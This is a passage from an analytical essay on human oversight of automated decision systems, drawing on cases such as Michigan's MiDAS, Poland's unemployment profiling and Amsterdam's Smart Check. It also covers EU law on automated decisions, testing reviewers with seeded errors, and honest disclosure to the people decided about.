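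The case strongly supports work at training time, but not the mere presence of humans at that stage. People chose cost as the target, and the industry itself evaluated such models by how well they predicted cost. Outsiders found the fault, and they had access to health records and a reason to question the target.

### Fraud findings with and without an investigator

Reviewers look more effective in the records of MiDAS, the system Michigan used from October 2013 to August 2015 to detect and punish unemployment fraud. After a lawsuit and pressure from a member of Congress, the state re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The agency reversed 85% of the findings in the 40,195 cases that the computer had resolved, and 44% in the 22,589 cases that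 the computer had referred to an investigator.

If the investigators had caused the whole difference, they would have prevented almost half of the wrong findings. But nobody assigned cases to them at random, and the two groups probably differed from the start. The best account of how they differed is in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in a lawsuit against the system's contractors and agency officials.

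Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS had no way to establish intent. When it found a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent them a questionnaire and applied a set of if-then rules to the reply. It found people guilty by default if they did not answer within 10 or 14 days. Many had stopped claiming benefits years earlier, and the questionnaire went to an online account or an old address. The emails telling them to check their accounts did not mention fraud. MiDAS also found anyone guilty who ticked "I needed the money" as the reason for claiming, even if they had denied on the same form that they intentionally gave false information.

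In most of the misrepresentation cases that federal monitors examined, the computer had based its decision on the claimant's failure to return the questionnaire. The later review overturned every finding based on a missing answer. The automated group therefore contained many of the weakest cases, while investigators presumably handled more cases in which the claimant had replied. Some of the gap between 85% and 44% comes from this difference in cases rather than from the investigators' work.

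Investigators also worked with wage figures that the system's design could distort. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and if they did not break the total down, the system spread it evenly over 13 weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the system would credit her with $500 for each week. She would then seem to have been working while she claimed benefits.

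By the time of its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that staff had handled and reversed 47.5% of them. Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of these reversals. If that proportion held in the final review, averaging accounts for about 32 of the 44 percentage points. An investigator could have asked the employer for weekly figures, though the agency said employers often did not provide them.

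Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A reviewer is best placed to get this information from claimants, but the first time, the agency had either not tried or not succeeded.

### What counted as human involvement

Staff did very different work in cases labeled "human involvement." The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) described the second group as cases with staff involvement and contact with the claimant. According to the court, staff could carry out every stage except generating the questionnaire, but some stages involved little more than recording that no reply had arrived. Staff who decided on fraud could use the same if-then rules as the computer.

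Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows how little difference a human reviewer could make. In May 2014, an examiner reviewed her file and opened a fraud case after a former employer objected to her claim. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She says she didn't know about it, although someone checked the account 22 times before the agency found her guilty a year later for not responding. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

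The count of automated decisions depends on the definition. The agency's review classified 64% of the cases it examined as automated, but the court order also records an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of fraud determinations were potentially "auto-adjudicated".

The best-known error rate for MiDAS is 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure from a review of only some of the findings, but the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still gives it as the system's error rate in an explainer on the $20 million settlement for people the state had wrongly accused. Across both groups in the final review, the agency reversed about 70%. In most reversed cases, people had not intended to commit fraud but had received benefits they were not entitled to, so they could still owe money. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, and it left out 4,955 cases that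 had already gone through an appeal.

Staff might have been the first to notice the central fault, which was that the system presumed intent. One contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. Some of that reluctance may have been leniency, but some may have been the judgement about intent that the law required and the software could not make. The contractor treated the reluctance as a defect, and the design removed it.

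### Clerks who could change a profile

Poland kept clerks in the loop when its job centres began using an algorithm in 2014. The algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, as Niklas describes in *Profiling the unemployed*. About a third of them were in a category that excluded them from most employment programmes, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

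Clerks could change the computed category but, according to the accounts usually cited, did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The reasons given include lack of time, fear of a supervisor's reaction and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the last is automation bias in the ordinary sense. Fear of a supervisor's reaction resembles the bail judges' wish to avoid blame.

A low override rate could mean that clerks neglected their work, or that the algorithm put nearly everyone in the right category and left them little to change. Telling which would require knowing how many categories were wrong, and hardly anyone could check. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that restricted access to such algorithms makes it hard to learn whether the models behind them are sound.

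The rate may also omit some of what clerks did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes job centres where the computer made the final decision, others where its category was one part of a broader assessment, and cases in which the decision might be adjusted to suit the unemployed person's expectations. If a clerk got a different category by recording an answer differently, the statistics would not count it as an override.

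Much of the scheme's effect came from choices that no clerk could reverse. Mazur and her co-authors compared the algorithm with the law it was meant to implement and found discrepancies that amounted to political decisions. Yet the government did not disclose how the tool worked or consult other public bodies, employers, unions or civil society groups about it, although it would have done so for legislation.

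Civil society groups and Poland's data protection authority had criticised the system before it began. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the rules on the data the system used belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation. The government scrapped the system the following year, so it was ended by objections from outside the job centres rather than by the clerks' power to override it.

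### Consulting benefit recipients in Amsterdam

Amsterdam consulted people before it used its welfare model, Smart Check. The model was meant to select which benefit applications to investigate, a choice caseworkers had been making. More than half of the caseworkers' investigations found nothing wrong, and an investigation could involve a demand for bank statements or an unannounced home visit. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

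The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by three news organisations. In late 2021, Amsterdam presented its plan for the welfare model to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to their objections, the city reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age. The model it eventually tested used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and earlier benefits.

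In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the project, which its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, opposed it.

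The council had a voice, in Thibaut and Walker's sense, but no control over the decision. Being heard did not make the members trust the project. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, one of its longest-serving members. The project's manager doubted that any version would have won them over. The members were advocates for benefit recipients, not a sample of applicants, so their reaction doesn't show how an ordinary applicant would feel on learning of such a council's involvement.

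### Tests before launch and a pilot afterwards

Amsterdam tested its model for bias more thoroughly than most organisations do. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published by Lighthouse Reports, one of the three organisations behind the investigation, describes the tests. The first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite bias. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

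Which group the model appeared to treat unfairly depended on how the city defined fairness. In one set of test data, the first model flagged 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to face an unjustified investigation. But 33% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% of those on Dutch applicants, so someone who judges fairness by the share of flags that are wrong could conclude that the model was unfair to Dutch people.

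The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It did this by weighting past cases differently in the training data. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the repaired model. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Some of this reversal may be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, the 22% difference between the sexes would fall just short of statistical significance.

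Accounts also differ on whether the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick out applications that deserved one. According to the city's project account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

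One likely cause of the extra investigations was the training data, which came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The city could have dealt with this by raising the cutoff for a flag. The labels themselves were harder to fix because, as the city admitted, they depended on subjective judgement.

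According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. Staff also had training and instructions against automation bias. These steps could prevent a wrongful refusal, but only the first employee's check could prevent an unnecessary investigation, which was the harm the city had set out to reduce.

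### What consultation could not settle

In November 2023, the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

In its account of the project, the city says citizen participation played a crucial role. The council's objections may well have made politicians less willing to defend a model with doubtful results. But the project continued for well over a year after the council advised against it, and ended only after the pilot. Consultation changed which facts the model used, but the city could learn how the model would treat new applicants only by measuring it.

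Testing also could not resolve the council's main objection, that the city should not profile poor people to find a small number of fraudulent claims, because the objection would apply even to a model with equal error rates. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions such as when profiling is justified. The elected council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, when most of the design was finished.

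The process remained unfair after Amsterdam stopped the model, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said the Participation Council had always considered the old process discriminatory too. The city has promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

### How these cases came to light

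These four systems are not a random sample. MiDAS became known because it harmed tens of thousands of people, some of whom sued. Obermeyer and colleagues could study the risk score because they had access that outsiders seldom get, although they argue that the model was typical of its industry. Amsterdam handed over its code and documents at once, whereas Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar records elsewhere. Cities that keep their models secret may well test them less carefully.

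This kind of selection favours faults introduced during training. A poor target or a bad default rule affects thousands of people in the same way, so researchers or courts can find the pattern, while a loan officer who wrongly refuses the courier leaves only one unremarkable file. Successes at either stage are even harder to see, since a tester who corrects a model before launch prevents the scandal that would have been recorded. The cases therefore cannot show that trainers cause more harm than reviewers, or how often reviewers fail to correct trainers' mistakes.

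These records are better evidence about mechanisms, because one well-documented case can show that a mechanism exists. The hospital's model passed a test against its own target but underestimated the needs of Black patients. Any organisation whose model predicts a stand-in for what it wants to measure can check for the same problem.

Estimating how common such faults are would take a random sample of systems, including ones nobody has complained about. A public register could provide the sample if its entries included measured error rates and overrides, but registers are far from this. The Dutch entry for Smart Check, for example, gives no results from the pilot. It lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that the model picks out applications for investigation better than staff do.

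## Designing human oversight across the stages

Where an organisation puts its people depends partly on the law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Both laws attach duties to particular stages, but neither specifies how a bank should divide its staff between building a model and checking its decisions.

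### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The bank can therefore have an officer consider her case before it decides, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or automate the decision and offer her human intervention afterwards.

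Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an officer's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The officer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An officer with 72 seconds and a button marked "confirm" would probably fail this test, so the refusal would still be a fully automated decision in law.

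In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which maintained that the decision was the bank's. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under this ruling, the test is how lenders use the score in practice, so a formal right to depart from it is not enough. This creates a difficulty when a model is good, because loan officers who agree with its scores after careful thought leave the same record as officers who never think about them.

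Article 22 still applies as written, though the European Commission has proposed changing it. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the other EU institutions, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

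The AI Act also covers an earlier stage, training. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring people's credit, to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and examine them for bias. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This is the closest the article comes to regulating the choice of target variable, but it does not expressly require developers to test those assumptions. The developer of the hospital risk score could have recorded the assumption that cost stood for medical need without testing it.

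Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires evidence that overrides improve decisions, which is the gap Green criticises.

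None of these three duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing since updated, reports that by October 2026 standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

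| Rule | Stage | Main content | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Decision time and appeal | Limits on fully automated decisions, with human intervention on request | Applies; changes under negotiation |
| AI Act Article 10 | Training time | Suitable data, examined for bias | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, hiring and benefits |
| AI Act Article 14 | Training time, to enable later oversight | Design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Postponed to the same date |
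| AI Act Article 26 | Decision time and monitoring | Competent, trained overseers with authority | Postponed to the same date |
| AI Act Article 4a | Training time and monitoring | Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Applies |

For AI in regulated products, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028. The new Article 4a lets an organisation use data on characteristics such as ethnicity to check for bias, under strict safeguards and if other data will not do. A European bank can therefore already run many of the tests it will have to run from December 2027.

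### Which faults belong to which stage

The law lets a bank decide which faults each group of people should look for. A sensible rule is to put people where they can see evidence of a fault and where correcting it helps everyone the fault affects.

| Fault | Example at the bank | Where to look for it | What people there cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target or skewed labels | The model counts one late payment as a default | Training time | How rejected applicants would have repaid |
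| Missing fact or unusual circumstance | A client paid the courier late | Decision time | Whether the model misjudges similar people |
| Drift | Refusals of self-employed people slowly rise | Monitoring in bulk | The story behind any one case |
| Dispute | The courier says a recorded debt is not hers | Appeal | People who never complain |

A wrong target affects every application. A trainer can correct it once, while loan officers would have to notice the same fault thousands of times. The hospital's doctors corrected little of the bias that came from predicting cost, and changing the target would have affected far more patients. For the client who paid late, the officer is better placed than the trainer, because nobody had recorded that fact and no work on the model would reveal it.

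Trainers can also collect some of the missing labels for rejected applicants if the bank approves some of them as a trial. At the courier's score of 0.78, the bank expects to earn 0.78 × €1,200 and lose 0.22 × €4,800, an average loss of €120 per loan. Approving 100 self-employed applicants with scores like hers would cost about €12,000 if the model is right. If 90 of them repaid, the 95% interval for the true repayment rate would run from about 83% to 94%, above the predicted 78%, and the bank would know that the model underrates them. Defaulting would harm some of the borrowers, so the bank should keep the trial small and exclude people who plainly can't afford the loan.

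Drift means that a model's performance changes because the world or the data have changed. Suppose the bank has long refused 30% of self-employed applicants and the rate rises to 36%. An officer who handles 20 of these applications a month would see about seven refusals instead of six. A risk team looking at 1,000 applications would see 360 instead of 300, a difference about four times the variation expected from chance. The team would still have to find out whether the model had gone wrong or self-employed people had become riskier borrowers, and defaults can take a year to appear.

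The case for bulk monitoring rests more on reasoning than on trials. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice in working systems. They point out that a model can get worse without any obvious failure, while the computers running it appear to be working normally. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic conditions.

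Appeals suit disputed decisions because the person affected often holds the evidence. Whoever handles the appeal should be able to reverse the decision and should not be the person who made it. But a bank cannot assume that applicants who don't appeal agree with the decision. When Michigan re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it eventually reversed about 70% of them. A monitoring team should therefore also re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals.

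One objection to this scheme is that the kind of fault is not always obvious. The courier's dip in income is a missing fact, but it may also be a sign that the model assesses self-employed people wrongly. An officer who only overrides the refusal helps her but hides the pattern. Gaube and colleagues deal with this by having the people who check single outputs pass problems to those who can retrain or redesign the system. At the bank, officers could record a reason for each override, and trainers could look into any reason that keeps recurring. The scheme also depends on the bank wanting to find and fix faults. Some American lenders' testers can only advise, so the business side can ignore the faults they find and leave them unfixed.

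### A human decision that adds no accuracy

So far, the only reason given for putting a person at any stage has been to get more decisions right. Some believe that people are owed a human decision about them even if it is no more accurate than an algorithm's.

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave one version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be subject to judgement, because someone who could stand in the defendant's place has reason to take seriously what a verdict means. A machine cannot be in that position, however accurate it is. Another version is that a person must be answerable for the decision. In Faas and colleagues' workshops on AI grading, one participant thought that somebody had to be responsible for a student's grade, and "we can't say it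 is the AI".

The main objection is that the people subject to these decisions suffer from the additional mistakes. If a system is right 90% of the time and a human 80%, requiring the human to decide produces 1,000 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. Being wrongly jailed or refused a benefit also harms a person's dignity. Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, doubted the case for a general right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and suggested a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

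The American job seekers valued a human decision about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants. This suggests they would give up a lot of accuracy to have a human decide, though they were choosing between hypothetical systems, and some may have assumed that the human would also catch errors.

The two arguments also support different kinds of oversight. Role reversal requires a human who really decides, and it is most persuasive where the state takes away someone's liberty. For a van loan, answerability is probably enough, and a bank can provide it by letting the model decide first and having an officer explain the refusal to the courier, listen to her and reopen the case. An organisation could also tell people the error rates and let them choose a human decision, as long as choosing it does not mean waiting months. Neither argument supports relying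 on trainers alone, or having an officer confirm every output, because that officer neither makes the decision nor has reasons to give for it.

### Conditions for useful review

The recent frameworks largely agree on what reviewers need, but they rest mainly on theory and earlier research. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees what, with which powers and information. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. This suggests that the template can reveal gaps in an oversight plan, but they did not measure whether using it reduces errors.

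Authority to override requires more than the technical means to do so. Gaube and colleagues also include the reviewer's willingness to act, which Polish clerks who feared a supervisor's reaction may have lacked. The evidence that authority helps comes mostly from real workplaces, such as the Pennsylvania hotline, where authority was not randomly assigned. Authority by itself can also do harm, as when the forecasters in Zurich were free to adjust a model's recommendations and made their predictions slightly worse.

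Reviewers also need time. In the grading workshops, 12 people with marking experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by marking every answer themselves, then decided this was inefficient and that they should check only some, but they disagreed about which. Some favoured answers with full marks or none, others borderline fails, and others whatever was easiest or most fun to check. A bank should not leave tired officers to choose which decisions to check. The workshops did not vary the time available or count the errors participants caught, so they show how people cope with too little time but not how much time is enough.

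There is better evidence for giving officers information the model lacks. The bail judges who beat the algorithm used facts it didn't have, and the hotline workers had heard the call. But most bail judges used their additional facts badly, so a bank should also tell officers how their past overrides turned out. Without that feedback, officers can't learn which facts matter.

Recording a judgement before seeing the output protects the reviewer's independence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think for themselves in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The three methods together reduced overreliance on a simulated AI compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked them less. The experiment used paid online workers. The German bankers who judged loans before seeing a network's rating were still no more accurate than the network. Judging first also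 requires the officer to assess every file in full, which the workshop participants found frustrating. It is most practical for a sample of cases or the hardest ones, where it also shows the bank how often the model changes an officer's mind and whether the change is for the better.

Sending reviewers only some cases makes it feasible to meet the other conditions. An officer who spends ten minutes on a file can read 48 in an eight-hour day, or 12% of the 400 in the earlier example. Selective review can also reduce errors where full review would increase them. In the system with 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors but overturns 5% of correct decisions leaves 1,050 errors after reviewing everything. If half the errors lie among the 2,000 applications nearest the cutoff, and the reviewer sees only these, they remove 200 errors and create 75, which leaves 875.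 Among the other 8,000, the same reviewer would remove 200 errors and create 375.

These figures assume that the reviewer is equally good at both kinds of case, although cases near the cutoff may be harder. One workshop participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". But a model with a systematic fault can make errors with high confidence scores, so the bank should also review a random sample of the other cases, including approvals. Selective review may also do little to increase trust. In the experiment about Kim's loan, an employee who handled only low-confidence cases did not measurably raise perceived fairness.

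A field study of reviewers' everyday work suggests that they also need a shared standard and a way to see what their feedback changes. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their feedback had any effect, since the researchers used it to change the assistant only once. They also had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and seen it the opposite way in another.

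The researchers then improved the software. Tutors liked being able to choose which chats to review and share interesting ones with each other, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot make up for the missing standard, and that somebody has to decide what the assistant ought to do. The study had only eight participants, who used the new features for about three weeks, and it did not measure how many errors they caught. It also concerned review after the event, but a loan officer who doesn't know whether to protect the bank from defaults or customers from wrongful refusals would face the same problem.

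### Testing a reviewer with seeded errors

Without waiting for better research, a bank can test its own reviewers by placing deliberately wrong cases, or seeded errors, in their ordinary queue and counting how many they catch. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check.

Suppose officers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, or 90%. With so few cases, luck matters, and the Wilson interval is a suitable way to show how much. If *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is

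(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the officers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%, so they may be missing as few as one error in 25 or as many as one in five. Narrowing the interval to about three points either side would take nearly 400 seeded errors.

The overall rate can also hide a weakness with one kind of error. The officers might have caught all 30 one-off errors but only 15 of 20 cases in which the model misread self-employment. The interval for the self-employment cases runs from 53% to 89%. The bank can seed only faults that someone has thought of, so a good result does not show that reviewers would notice other faults.

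A catch rate means little without the rate of wrongful overrides, because an officer who reverses every decision catches every seeded error. The bank must therefore also test officers on cases that the system got right. Suppose the same officers overturn 12 of 100 such cases. If the system is wrong in 10% of its real decisions, 10,000 applications contain 1,000 errors, and the officers correct 900 of them. But they also overturn 12% of the 9,000 correct decisions, which adds 1,080 errors. Despite the officers' high catch rate, the total rises from 1,000 errors to 1,180.

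Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the confidence interval for 12 out of 100 runs from about 7% to 20%, which includes the 10% rate at which these officers break even. The bank would need about 1,000 cases in which the decision was right to measure the rate to within two percentage points. Most real decisions are right, so a test needs more right cases than wrong ones.

Clear mistakes, such as another person's debt on the file, make fairer test cases than repaid loans presented as refusals. A risky loan sometimes gets repaid, so an officer who upholds the refusal isn't necessarily wrong. Seeds should also be rare, because officers may become more suspicious than usual if a fifth of the queue is suddenly wrong. At one seed in every 100 files, 50 seeds need 5,000 files, or about 104 days' work for an officer who reads 48 a day, so a bank will usually have to test a team rather than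 an individual. The bank should tell officers that it runs such tests, and its software must stop any seeded decision from reaching a real customer.

Seeded tests would also help with the difficulty SCHUFA creates, because officers who rarely depart from the score but catch nearly all the seeded errors are evidently reading the files.

### What to tell decision subjects

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract, the Court of Justice held that this includes explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. But because these duties apply mainly to fully automated decisions, a bank that has an officer sign off on every refusal may owe the courier less of an explanation than one that automates openly. The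 bank therefore has a reason to exaggerate what the officer does.

An honest letter describes the part a person played in the decision. For example, the bank might write: "Our credit model refused your application because your income fell in March. No one has read your file. If you send us documents, an officer who can approve the loan will read them within ten working days. Last year, officers approved 180 of the 600 applications that customers asked them to reconsider." The courier would learn from this letter that her invoice could matter and roughly what her chances are. She would learn neither from "A member of our credit team has reviewed your application", even if it were true.

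The bank can be honest about automation without losing much perceived fairness. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, giving an individual reason made an automated decision seem fairer than adding a human signature did. But explanations can also discourage people from appealing, so the letter should display how to reach an officer as prominently as the reason.

If officers know that the bank publishes how often they change decisions, they might override some for show. A low override rate is also hard to interpret. The bank could also publish the results of its seeded tests, including wrongful overrides.

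Claims about training need the same care. If the bank says only that "Experts helped to build our model", the courier doesn't learn what they could change. The bank should state what the model predicts, who tested it and how its errors differ between groups. If it consulted self-employed people, it should also report what they advised and what it did in response. Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about its welfare model, and they advised the city to stop. If the city had told applicants about the consultation but not the advice, it would have misled them.

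Before sending such a letter to everyone, the bank can show it to a few hundred customers and ask whether anyone read the file, what that person could have changed, and how often that happens. If most of them believe an officer weighed the case when nobody did, the bank needs to rewrite the letter, even if every sentence in it is accurate.
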